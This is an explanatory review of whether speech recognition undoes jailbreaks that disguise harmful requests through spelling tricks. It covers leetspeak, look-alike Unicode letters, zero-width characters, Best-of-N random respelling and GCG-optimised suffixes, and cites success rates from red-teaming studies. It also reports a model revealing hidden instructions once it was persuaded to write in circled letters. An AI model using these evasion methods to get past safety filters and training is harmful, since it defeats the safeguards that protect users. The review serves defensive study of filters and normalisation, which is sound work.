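# Does speech recognition remove jailbreaks that hide words by spelling them strangely?

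## How text spelling tricks work and what a speech recognizer writes down

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to do something its developers built it to refuse. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) sorts jailbreaks by the level of language they exploit. One class, "orthographic" techniques, keeps the wording of a request but changes its script, encoding or lettering. A writer may replace letters with digits (leetspeak), encode the text in Base64, or write English words in a foreign alphabet.

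Developers protect chatbots against harmful requests in two main ways, filters and safety training. A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the chatbot, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks any it classifies as harmful. In safety training, developers train the chatbot itself on many harmful requests until it declines them. Both methods depend on words being written roughly as they are in a dictionary. A character-level disguise changes a word's characters so that it no longer has this form but a language model can still read it.

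Speech interferes with this trick because typed characters can't be heard. A speech recognizer, which turns recorded speech into text, normally uses standard spelling, however the speaker imagined the words spelled. A disguised request spoken to a chatbot may therefore lose its disguise before it reaches any filter or model.

### Why changed characters get past a filter

Suppose a filter blocks the word "pineapple" using a keyword list, the simplest kind of filter. It compares strings character by character, so "p1neapple" does not match. Neither does "pineаpple" with a Cyrillic "а", although it looks the same to a human reader. The filter compares the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, which are 0061 for the Latin letter and 0430 for the Cyrillic one.

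More elaborate filters are themselves language models, and strange spellings first cause problems for them in the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model works with. Tokenizers usually use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur most often in a large body of text, so a common word becomes one token while a very rare string stays in pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an example using 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o cuts into 128 tokens. After a Caesar cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, the text takes 294 tokens, and the average token shrinks from 4.8 characters to 2.1.

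A filter trained to recognize harm in ordinary tokens now has to classify fragments it rarely saw in training. The chatbot behind it may have been trained on more or different text, and can often still decode the message. Zychlinski and Kainan attribute the gap between filter and chatbot to this difference in training data. Rao and colleagues already treated the chatbot's decoding ability as well known in 2023.

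Fragmentation can also reveal the disguise. Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts, rewrote each in five ways (binary code, Base64, Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak) and counted characters per token. One cut-off for each tokenizer, between 2.69 and 2.92, separated disguised from plain prompts with more than 99% accuracy. However, they had disguised those prompts from beginning to end. One altered word in a long request barely changes the average, so for mixed text they propose moving a window of about five tokens along the prompt. A character-level disguise therefore works better against a filter that looks only for particular words than against one that looks for strange text. The next section gives the success rates of such disguises in text, meaning the share of harmful test requests that a model answers.

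### How a recognizer arrives at a spelling

OpenAI's Whisper is a convenient example of a speech recognizer. A 2025 survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, calls it the most prominent model trained on the imperfect transcripts that accompany audio on the web. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe how it works in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Whisper first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the encoder turns this table into an internal representation. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript token by token, choosing each token based on the sound and the text written so far. Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model", meaning that it predicts text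 using the recording as evidence.

Whisper learned to spell from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio and doesn't look words up in a dictionary. If the people who typed those transcripts wrote "pineapple" whenever someone said it, Whisper will too. It can also pick up their other habits. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many web transcripts label their speakers, so the model had learned to output names even when the recording gave no clue to them. Brief further training on transcripts without these labels fixed the problem.

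Whisper could in principle write a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. Its tokenizer works on bytes, and Radford and colleagues note that it may output any string in UTF-8, the usual encoding of Unicode text. They trained it on raw transcripts "without any significant standardization", so it writes capitals, commas and digits much as human transcribers typed them. Odd characters stay out of its output mostly because transcribers seldom type them. To improve quality, rather than to catch disguised words, the team removed machine-made transcripts (often recognizable by text all in capitals or without commas), recordings whose spoken language did not match the transcript, and sources that still looked poor after a check of their error rates. Software built on Whisper can also restrict which characters it writes. *Source code for expert.data.annotation.transcribe*, which documents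 one such tool, describes a setting that suppresses most special characters except common punctuation.

For Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues trained recognizers on readings of the New Testament in 1,107 languages (*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, 2023). Before training, they applied text normalization, which rewrites text into a plain form. They put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and leftover web-page code, and applied NFKC, a Unicode procedure that gives each character one consistent encoding and turns many decorative letters, such as full-width or mathematical bold ones, into plain letters.

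NFKC does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, so it would leave a Cyrillic "а" unchanged. The model's output layer is a stronger barrier because it contains only the characters found in the training transcripts. In the version with a separate output layer for each language, a recognizer set to English cannot output a Cyrillic letter unless a stray one appeared in the English transcripts. Digits are less clear-cut because many of the source texts write numbers as digits, which Pratap and colleagues removed while matching text to audio and restored afterwards.

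A model that writes character by character can still produce "pinapple". A language model, here meaning a component that scores how likely a sequence of words is, helps prevent this. When Pratap and colleagues compared their system with Whisper, they added n-gram models, which record how often short runs of words occur in web text, and used them to choose among possible transcripts. Whisper's decoder partly does this itself, having been trained on transcripts that Pratap and colleagues estimate contain 6.8 billion words. Both systems therefore favor common written forms over very rare ones such as disguised spellings.

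### The formatting step can add symbols

Many commercial recognizers also edit the words after recognizing them. Microsoft's *How to prepare display text format training data for custom speech* says that the company's service first produces "lexical text", the bare words, and then formats it into "display text". The main formatting operation is inverse text normalization, which replaces spoken forms with written ones. Microsoft's *Display text formatting with speech to text* gives examples such as "nine hundred dollars", which becomes "$900", and "support at help dot com", which becomes an email address. In dictation mode, a speaker can also say "forward slash" to get the symbol.

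A recognizer can therefore output digits and symbols without unusual training transcripts, provided the speaker pronounces them. This formatting step involves guesswork. *Punctuation, capitalization, and ITN*, a page from the speech recognition vendor Soniox, gives the example of "two thirty", which may be a time, a quantity or just two words. It notes that formatting can go wrong even when the recognizer got every word right.

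The same stage can also disguise words at the character level. By default, Microsoft's service replaces letters in profane words with asterisks in the display text but keeps the full word in the lexical text. If a developer passes the display text to a filter, the filter could therefore receive a masked word that the speaker said plainly.

Word error rate, the usual measure of a recognizer's accuracy, is of little help in tracing such effects. It is the number of deleted, inserted and substituted words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the original. It can exceed 100%, because a recognizer can insert any number of words; the small version of Whisper reached 118.6% on one set of Bengali recordings. Before scoring English transcripts, Radford and colleagues remove most symbols and accents and convert spelled-out numbers to digits, so that harmless differences of style don't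 count as errors. This is sensible for measuring recognition, but it means that a low word error rate doesn't show which characters the recognizer printed.

### The same-sound argument

Whether a disguise can survive speech at all depends first on the sound. Write *s* for the written string that a speaker has in mind, *u* for what the speaker pronounces, *a* for the recorded audio and *t* for the transcript. They form a chain:

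*s* → *u* → *a* → *t*

Assume that each step depends only on the one before it. The speaker's voice and the background noise may vary, but they vary in the same way whatever spelling the speaker was thinking of. If two strings *s*₁ and *s*₂ have the same pronunciation, then for every possible transcript *t*

P(*t* | *s*₁) = P(*t* | *s*₂).

Once the pronunciation is fixed, the transcript contains no further information about the original spelling, or I(S; T | U) = 0 in the notation of information theory. Two recordings of "pineapple" may still produce different transcripts, for example because a door slammed during one of them, but the difference does not indicate which spelling the speaker intended. A better recognizer would not help, because the audio contains no information about the spelling beyond the pronunciation.

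The equation does not determine which spelling the recognizer writes. It would also hold for a recognizer that always wrote "p1neapple". A recognizer normally writes "pineapple" because its training transcripts and language model make that spelling highly probable, though not certain. Homophones such as "flour" and "flower" sound the same, so the recognizer has to choose between them from context, and either choice is standard spelling.

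Serbian is a natural example with whole alphabets, since people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic. A listener cannot tell from a spoken Serbian sentence which alphabet the speaker would have used, so a speech recognizer needs something other than the sound to choose one. Pratap and colleagues treated the two written forms as separate languages for speech recognition, each with its own label, but merged them for identifying the spoken language, where spelling does not matter.

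The assumptions can fail. A speaker who stumbles over the digit in "p1neapple" puts a trace of the spelling into the sound. Whisper can also take the preceding part of a transcript as context, and if an odd spelling got into that text, it could influence what follows. A more ordinary exception is a spoken instruction such as "write it with a one", which is part of the audio.

The converse is weaker. If two strings sound different, the difference reaches the recognizer and *may* survive, but noise can hide it and a language model can correct it away. Applied to "pineapple", the argument gives these predictions for a person speaking:

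- With a Cyrillic "а", the speaker sees an ordinary word and says it. The recognizer should write "pineapple" in Latin letters, and the filter's keyword list works again.
- With a digit, as in "p1neapple", the result depends on the speaker. Someone who reads the digit as the letter it stands for says "pineapple" and loses the disguise. Someone who says "p, one, neapple" has made a different sound, and the transcript may contain "one" or, after inverse text normalization, "1".
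- Spelled letter by letter, the word becomes nine letter names, from "pee" to "ee". The sound of "pineapple" never occurs. The recognizer may write separate capitals, join them into a word or mistake one letter for another, and a later section looks at which of these happens, but it has no reason to treat the sequence as the ordinary spoken word.

Look-alike symbols and leetspeak should disappear when people read them aloud as the words they stand for. Ciphers, phonetic alphabets and spoken codes change what a listener hears, so they may get through speech recognition. Scrambled words may also get through if the reader tries to pronounce them as written instead of silently correcting them.

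### A person speaking and software reading aloud

Most experiments on spoken jailbreaks use text-to-speech, software that reads written text aloud, instead of a human speaker, because it is cheap and repeatable. For example, *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) converted 4,700 test questions with Google's text-to-speech and then altered features such as speed, pitch and accent. Using software instead of a person has little effect on the wording when questions are in standard spelling. It can decide the result for disguised text, because the software determines the pronunciation, *u*, and may produce one that no human reader would.

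TikTok users often respell words that they expect the platform to suppress. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, an interview by Yates (2024), the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun recounts how users typed "le$bean" for "lesbian". A person reading this aloud would have said "lesbian", but TikTok's text-to-speech feature said "le dollar bean", which caught on as a joke and then as a self-description.

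A recognizer would have transcribed the human reading as "lesbian", but from the software's reading it could at best have written three words that wouldn't match a keyword list for the original. This happens because text-to-speech systems perform text normalization before they speak, expanding digits and symbols into words, so that "$5" becomes "five dollars". The same rule produces nonsense inside a respelled word. Other respellings in the interview, such as "whyte" for "white", would probably sound the same whether a person or the software read them.

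Text-to-speech software may likewise read the Cyrillic "а" in "pineаpple" as a Latin letter, skip it, or pronounce the word as two pieces. If researchers feed disguised text to this software and the chatbot refuses or fails to understand, they have tested the text-to-speech software along with the recognizer. The result shows little about what would happen if a person who knew the intended word said it aloud. A success also wouldn't show that the disguise works when a person speaks it.

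### Systems without a transcript

Everything so far assumes that a transcript exists. This is true of a cascaded system, in which a speech recognizer writes a transcript and a text model answers it. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives Amazon Alexa, Apple's Siri and ChatGPT's early voice mode as examples. An audio-native model takes in sound as a sequence of numerical representations, with no separate transcript. Both designs remain in use. *AuRA* (2026) describes cascades as practical because developers can reuse mature recognizers, but calls the transcript a bottleneck between speech and the language model.

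That bottleneck is the part of a cascade that helps against character-level disguises. It discards whatever the written words do not record, including tone of voice and accent. He et al. showed what can get through without it. They played GPT-4o one sentence, a claim to be a great construction worker, in 43 synthetic voices and asked whether the speaker deserved promotion. The model recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. A cascade that transcribed all 43 recordings correctly would have given its text model the same sentence every time.

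An audio-native model also can't distinguish "p1neapple" from "pineapple" if the two sound alike. But it doesn't first convert speech into standard written text that a filter can inspect. A word spelled aloud or spoken in code reaches the model as sound, so a keyword filter can't check it unless the developer also runs a speech recognizer.

In practice, the two designs can behave much alike. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared audio-native models with cascades built from Whisper and the same underlying language model. On sorting news stories by topic, the model Ultravox agreed with its matching cascade with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In one question, both mistook "mountie" for "Amante" and lost the clue that the answer was in Canada.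 When Billa translated the models' internal states into vocabulary, words from the transcript appeared. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether film reviews were positive.

Billa used ordinary classification tasks and no disguised requests, so it is only a conjecture that, with jailbreaks, a model like Ultravox would lose roughly what a cascade loses. Qwen2-Audio is harder to predict. In either design, if the disguise is lost, the plain request remains, and the model may still answer it. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as a success if Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, classed it as harmful and it ran to more than 50 words. When they spoke their more explicit questions without any disguise or audio editing, the success rate was 47.5% for the audio-native model BLSP and 0.7% for GPT-4o's audio version, which they tested on a smaller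 sample.

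## Leetspeak, scrambled letters and unusual Unicode characters

Leetspeak, look-alike letters and several other methods disguise a word but leave it readable. Leetspeak can use symbols as well as digits, as in "pine@pple". Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, so a writer can insert dozens into a word without visibly changing it. Writers also put full stops between letters, capitalize at random or scramble the middle of a word, as in "pinpaeple", which most people can still read.

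Ordinary users try these tricks on chat filters, and researchers have tried them on hate-speech detectors and chatbots. Chatbots are a harder target because a request has to get past the safety training and still be clear enough for the model to answer, while a word only has to look unfamiliar to get past a detector.

### Getting past filters and detectors

Players of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, respell words after its chat filter blocks them. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik and colleagues recorded the chat windows of four games and extracted about 2 million messages from the video. They read 12,612 messages involving 94 users whose earlier messages the filter had masked with hash marks. One user asked for someone's "n@me". Others wrote "CHAT5" for "chats" and "d8ing" for "dating", or split "number" into two messages, "numbe" and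 "r".

Roblox filters messages before it displays them, so every respelling on the screen had got past the filter. Failed attempts appear only as hash marks, which hide what the user typed, and Kaushik and colleagues give no success rates. The software that read the video sometimes mistook hash marks for "H" or "4", so a few odd spellings may be misreadings.

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, tested altered spellings on two hate-speech detectors, Google's Perspective and the open-source program HateSonar. They used 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015. They deleted the words of each tweet one at a time to find which deletion lowered Perspective's toxicity score most, then altered that word. Their "leetspeak" substituted look-alike Unicode letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one. Other versions put five zero-width spaces between neighboring letters, or swapped letters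 near the middle of the two most hateful words, so that "walks" would become "wklas". They also tried replacing all the spaces in a tweet with underscores, or deleting them. The best attack got 86.8% of the hateful text past detection.

That figure probably applies to old detectors, because the paper appeared in 2025 but refers to a 2018 crime as happening "last year". For some heavily altered tweets, Perspective returned no score, only a message that it needed more training data for the language. One of Kahu and Ahuja's measures counts these cases as evasions, although a platform could just as well hold such tweets back. An earlier attack had also stopped working. When Kahu and Ahuja resubmitted another team's examples, which had misspelled abusive words and punctuation between letters, Perspective gave them high toxicity scores.

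### Ten thousand spellings of one request

The best-known attack on chatbots that uses odd spelling works by trying many variants of the same request. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that scrambles some letters in a harmful request, capitalizes others at random and alters individual characters. It sends the result to a chatbot, and GPT-4o grades the answer. If the answer is harmless, the program tries a new random variant, up to 10,000 times.

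The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests, and manually checked every answer that the grader flagged. They counted a request as answered if at least one variant produced relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. By this generous count, GPT-4o answered 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 78%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, in standard spelling.

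Much smaller budgets also worked. With 100 variants per request, the success rate was 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate *R* grew with the number of variants *N* roughly as

−log *R* = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* differ between models. Claude's two success rates imply a *b* of about 0.28, so a hundredfold increase in attempts divides −log *R* by about 3.6. Extending the curve to a million variants would give a success rate of about 93%, though the team checked its forecasts only over a tenfold increase in attempts.

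When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a successful variant, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so success did not depend on one particular misspelling. They think the attack works because a chatbot's answers are partly random and changing the spelling makes them vary more, so a few of many attempts succeed. With 500 attempts, altered spellings had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of repeating the plain request, depending on the model.

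### Results on newer models

Unusual alphabets had mixed effects on language models in 2024. In *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, Daniel and Pal (2024) tested 15 models with text in circled, full-width, mathematical and other decorative letters. Many models didn't understand it. GPT-3.5 treated most such text as a request for a Python program, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini mistook text in one mathematical alphabet for a question about complex numbers. Claude 3 Sonnet could read and write circled letters. After a user persuaded it to answer in them, it revealed hidden instructions that it had refused to show in ordinary text. Daniel and Pal mostly describe single exchanges, so their work shows that the trick was possible but not how often it succeeded.

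Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sent 300 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download, in plain English and in several disguises. An automated judge separated harmful answers from safe ones and from those in which the model had misunderstood the request. Mistral 7B answered nearly every plain-English request, so this report gives its results separately from the average of the other four models (two of Google's Gemma models and two of Meta's Llama models).

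| Form of the request | Mistral 7B: harmful answers | Mistral 7B: misunderstood | Other four: harmful answers | Other four: misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 91.0% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 58.7% | 18.3% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Leetspeak | 8.3% | 84.3% | 0.9% | 24.5% |
| Zero-width characters | 82.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Leetspeak reduced harmful answers, but often because the models could not read it. For example, Mistral 7B interpreted "573p-by-573p", meaning "step-by-step", as a picture size of 573 by 573 pixels. Look-alike letters were easier to read and did not significantly change how often the other four models gave harmful answers.

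The test disguised requests more heavily than a careful user would. Maddula converted whole requests, whereas a user can disguise one word and leave the rest readable. Maddula also put the zero-width characters before and after the request instead of inside its words, and added emojis to the other disguises. The judge also overcounted misunderstandings. A human reader checked 29 answers to leetspeak and other heavy disguises that the judge had labeled misunderstandings, and agreed on 19.

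Larger models seem to read leetspeak better without becoming much easier to jailbreak. Maddula reports OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B separately because part of its run used different settings. It misunderstood 4% of the leetspeak requests and handled 94% safely, and its harmful answers rose from 1.0% in plain English to 1.7%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks, including leetspeak, reduce the performance of Anthropic's Claude models. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on biology and other science questions, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. However, most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs to block harmful exchanges.

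A single attempt in leetspeak therefore looks weak against recent models, whether they misread it, refuse it or are protected by a classifier. Neither study tested thousands of random spellings of each request, so they don't show how well Best-of-N would work today.

### Reading the disguises aloud

A person who recognizes the word will usually say "pineapple" however it is spelled, and the transcript then keeps no trace of the disguise because the spoken word sounds the same. Text-to-speech software, however, has to work from the characters. The table lists likely readings, which are inferences from how such software expands symbols, and products will differ.

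| Disguise | A person says | Text-to-speech may say | Transcript of the software's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1neapple | "pineapple" | "p one neapple" | several pieces, perhaps with a "1" |
| pine@pple | "pineapple" | "pine at pple" | "pine at" and a guess at the rest |
| p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e | "pineapple", or the letters one by one | letter names, perhaps with "dot" between them | separate letters, or a wrong word |
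| "pineapple" with zero-width characters inside | "pineapple" | "pineapple" if the software drops them, otherwise fragments | "pineapple" or fragments |
| pineаpple (Cyrillic "а") | "pineapple" | "pineapple", or the word with a gap | "pineapple" or fragments |
| pINeaPpLe | "pineapple" | "pineapple", perhaps with odd stress or some letters named | usually "pineapple" |
| pinpaeple | "pineapple", or a stumble | a nonsense word | the nearest real words |

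Sometimes a digit stands for its sound rather than its shape. A person reads the Roblox spelling "d8ing" as "dating", but the software might read it aloud as "d eight ing".

Tests on difficult but undisguised text suggest that such misreadings are realistic. In *EmergentTTS-Eval*, Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025) had text-to-speech systems read 1,645 passages aloud, transcribed the recordings with Whisper and computed word error rates. A disguised word would go through the same two steps of speech and transcription. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts had an error rate of 0.42% on passages made up of questions, but 29.9% on passages with web addresses, phone numbers, formulas and tongue twisters. The open-source MiniCPM reached 82.15% on the second kind. Part of the difference may come from formatting, since a transcript with "five dollars" doesn't match a text with "$5" even if the software read it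 correctly. But Manku and colleagues also describe real mistakes, including open-source systems that misread decimals and dropped digits. Their categories do not include leetspeak or look-alike letters.

Normalizing text before software reads it aloud does not always help. Manku and colleagues tried this with WeText, a rule-based program, which turned the decimal part of "$1,890.125375" into "point one dollars twenty five thousand three hundred and seventy five". An audio model judged each reading against a baseline reading. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4o-mini-tts won 51.69% of these comparisons without normalization, 50.06% with WeText, and 76.74% when the language model GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the text instead.

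Rules that misread an ordinary sum of money are unlikely to turn "pine@pple" back into "pineapple". TikTok's text-to-speech made a similar mistake when it read "le$bian" as "le dollar bean". A language model may instead restore the intended word before any speech is generated, in which case the experiment measures how well the language model corrects spelling. Some audio tests already include such a step. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) had a language model write out numbers and symbols in words, and rejected scripts with leftover markup, before they generated any speech. This suited their study of tone of voice, but the same procedure could remove a disguise from the script before it is recorded.

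None of these studies tested a filter or chatbot on transcripts of disguised spellings read aloud. Hughes and colleagues tested spoken requests, but people read them in their plain wording, and the random changes affected speed, pitch, volume and background sound. The claim that speech removes these disguises is therefore a prediction, which is strong when the reader is a person who knows the intended word but weak when text-to-speech software reads the text.

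If the 10,000 spellings in a Best-of-N attack all sound like the same sentence, the attacker has in effect repeated the plain request 10,000 times. Altered spelling's 3.5-fold to 22-fold advantage over plain repetition at 500 attempts should then largely disappear. The attacker could vary the sound instead, as Hughes and colleagues did.

Removing the disguise can make a system less safe. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 8.3% of requests in leetspeak and 91% in plain English, so an accurate transcript would make harmful answers from that model more likely. Speech recognition also doesn't remove disguises from the model's answer. The user who got Claude 3 Sonnet to write in circled letters claimed a disability and asked for them in ordinary English, which a recognizer would transcribe accurately.

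### Cleaning up text without audio

A developer can undo many of these disguises in the text itself. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a program that cleans a message before a classifier reads it. The program first looks for words with too much punctuation inside them, except web addresses, and rejoins their letters. It also removes zero-width characters and uses a lookup table to replace decorative and look-alike letters with keyboard ones. It restores the middle letters of words on a list of common abusive terms when the writer has replaced those letters with punctuation.

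Zero-width characters cut one model's accuracy to below 15% on HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detectors. Removing them brought an improvement of 48.89%, the largest that Bitton and colleagues report on that set. Among the disguises the program covers, inserted punctuation showed the smallest improvement, at 6.1%.

The program doesn't change other disguises, such as "Th!s is @ugmented tex7", misspellings like "texht", words run together and words split in two. Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write 98 hateful messages that would evade detection, and showed them the program's code halfway into the session. Many of the specialists used keyboard leetspeak and typos. Normalization raised the detectors' average score on these messages only from 39.52% to 41.32%.

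Leetspeak substitutions are harder to reverse than lookalike Unicode letters because the characters also have ordinary uses. A Cyrillic "а" inside an English word is almost certainly out of place, but a "7" may belong to a phone number, and a program that turned every "7" into a "t" would corrupt that number.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a more recent scanner with similar coverage, built to find hidden instructions in product descriptions that AI shopping agents read. According to the paper's table of encodings, the scanner catches Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width characters and full-width letters. It misses instructions in Base64 or in the percent codes used in web addresses, which it would have to decode first, and only partly catches identifiers split across several fields. The table does not include leetspeak.

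Speech adds little protection against look-alike, decorative and zero-width characters that a short program can't provide more easily. Bitton and colleagues' program needed no training and processed about 77 messages a second on an ordinary server. Speech could add more against keyboard leetspeak, scrambled letters and words run together, but there a person does the decoding before speech recognition begins, by recognizing the word in "p1neapple" and saying it.

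Text systems can imitate part of this. Kaushik and colleagues recommend approximate string matching, which accepts small differences, and regularly updated lists of slang and code words. "P1neapple" differs from "pineapple" in one position and "pinpaeple" in two, so a filter that allows two differences would catch both. Short words are harder, since "h4t" is as close to "hot" as it is to "hat". A language model could use the rest of the sentence to decide, but this would take more computation per message. For this reason, Bitton and colleagues avoided methods that require understanding words, and suggested combining normalization with retraining the classifier on disguised examples.

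Speech input also helps only where people can't type. If an app accepts both speech and text, a user who wants to keep the spelling "p1neapple" will type it, so the developer still needs the text normalizer.

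## Machine-optimized nonsense strings read aloud

Reading an optimized suffix aloud is the closest measured equivalent to reading a disguised spelling aloud. The suffix is a mostly meaningless string, found by computer search, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Like leetspeak or look-alike letters, it depends on particular written characters. Several teams have converted such suffixes to speech and compared the results with those of typed versions.

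### How a search produces a suffix

A chatbot that begins its answer with "Sure, here is" will often go on to complete it. The search looks for a suffix that makes such an opening as probable as possible. With *x* for the request, *z* for the suffix and *y* for the desired opening, it minimizes

L(*z*) = −log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It starts with an arbitrary string, typically 20 tokens long. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing each token would affect L and lists promising replacements. It then tries some of these replacements and keeps the best. After hundreds of rounds, the string tends to contain stray punctuation, pieces of words and words run together. IGCG is a later refinement of GCG.

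L(*z*) does not reward meaning or easy pronunciation. The search scores an exact sequence of tokens, and an added space or a lost capital letter can produce a different sequence that the search may never have scored.

Unlike a disguised word, an optimized suffix has no standard spelling that speech recognition could restore. It also doesn't hide the request, which comes before it in plain words that a keyword filter can find. If speech recognition garbles the suffix, the model receives the plain request followed by some odd words. These experiments can therefore show whether exact characters survive being read aloud and transcribed, but not whether losing those characters makes a filter work again.

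### Word error rates of spoken suffixes

"pineapple}] teapotNow ==lich" is a harmless string made up for illustration. Text-to-speech software might skip the brackets, read the two equals signs as "equals equals" and pronounce "lich" like "leash". The recognizer would then write "pineapple teapot now equals equals leash". After the scoring program removes punctuation and capitals, the original has three words and the transcript has six. Two substitutions and three insertions give a word error rate of 5/3, or about 1.67.

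The measure counts "teapot now" as an error, although the two versions sound the same, and ignores the missing brackets.

*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates for four kinds of jailbreak passed through Alibaba Cloud's text-to-speech and speech recognition. Prompts with GCG and IGCG suffixes often had rates above 0.75, and some exceeded 1. Prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN, which generate jailbreaks in fluent sentences, stayed below 0.05. The software was the same in each case, so the difference came from the text.

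Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJailbreak*, obtained a lower average word error rate, 49%, with other software. They used the open-source program XTTS-V2 to read GCG suffixes aloud and Whisper to transcribe the recordings. Punctuation, which XTTS-V2 could not pronounce, made up about 7% of the suffix text. They attribute the remaining errors to invented words that the software can pronounce but a recognizer doesn't transcribe as intended. This would fit recognizers' general tendency to produce common written forms, but the error rate alone doesn't show whether the recognizer corrected the words or the text-to-speech software mispronounced them.

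### Success in text and in speech

Ling and colleagues also tested whether the prompts still worked. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful test requests, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. Their non-refusal score is the share of requests that the model did not refuse, so a confused or useless answer also counts. The table gives this score for typed and then spoken prompts. It covers only cases where the team attacked the same model they had used to develop the prompt. The averages are simple means across the four models.

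| Target model | GCG | IGCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.592 → 0.020 | 0.168 → 0.000 | 0.136 → 0.140 | 0.540 → 0.300 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.656 → 0.160 | 0.364 → 0.320 | 0.484 → 0.580 | 0.500 → 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.412 → 0.100 | 0.128 → 0.020 | 0.236 → 0.260 | 0.884 → 0.880 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.780 → 0.520 | 0.368 → 0.440 | 0.612 → 0.540 | 0.924 → 0.940 |
| Average | 0.610 → 0.200 | 0.257 → 0.195 | 0.367 → 0.380 | 0.712 → 0.655 |

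GCG succeeded less often on every model when its prompts were read aloud. On Llama, it went from succeeding on about 30 of 50 requests to just one. PAIR's average success rate did not fall, and AutoDAN's fell substantially only on Llama.

IGCG fits the pattern less well. Its scores on Llama and Qwen were already low in text, and speech barely lowered its score on Gemma and raised it on Mistral. The rise may be chance, since a score near 0.4 from 50 requests has a standard error of about 0.07. On Gemma, a second score gives a clearer result because it also measures how specific and convincing the answers were. On that score, IGCG fell from 0.207 to 0.118 and GCG from 0.582 to 0.093. Gemma still answered many of the spoken IGCG prompts, but less usefully.

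The suffix may have contributed little to GCG's remaining 0.520 on Mistral, because Maddula's test showed that Mistral 7B answers most harmful requests without any jailbreak. Ling and colleagues' comparison has no row for plain requests, so it doesn't show how much the suffix contributed, even in text.

### How much of the loss came from transcription

The text-to-speech audio for the prompts in the table passed through an acoustic path that degraded the sound before it reached the recognizer, so the drop in GCG's scores combines the effects of pronunciation, distortion and transcription.

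PAIR and AutoDAN prompts went through the same path, which makes them a partial control. On Llama, AutoDAN kept about 56% of its typed score. If GCG had kept the same share, it would have scored about 0.33 in speech instead of 0.02. Some other cause therefore lowered the scores of the nonsense strings far more than those of the fluent prompts. That cause could still involve the distortion, because a recognizer can guess a muffled word from the rest of a sentence, but a meaningless string provides little context.

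The word error rates avoid this problem because Ling and colleagues calculated them from the text-to-speech audio itself. Pronunciation and transcription alone were therefore enough to change most of the words. It is less certain how many attacks failed as a result. Playing clean and degraded recordings of the same GCG prompts to the same models would separate this effect from that of the degraded audio.

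Chen and colleagues provide a second test without the degraded path. They tested 50 spoken AdvBench requests on FunAudioLLM, a cascaded system, and on three audio-native models. An attack succeeded if any of ten attempts at a prompt produced a harmful answer. GCG was ineffective on the cascaded system, although jailbreaks in ordinary language worked there. GCG did better on the audio-native models, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the absence of a transcript, but even there it succeeded only slightly more often than the plain spoken request.

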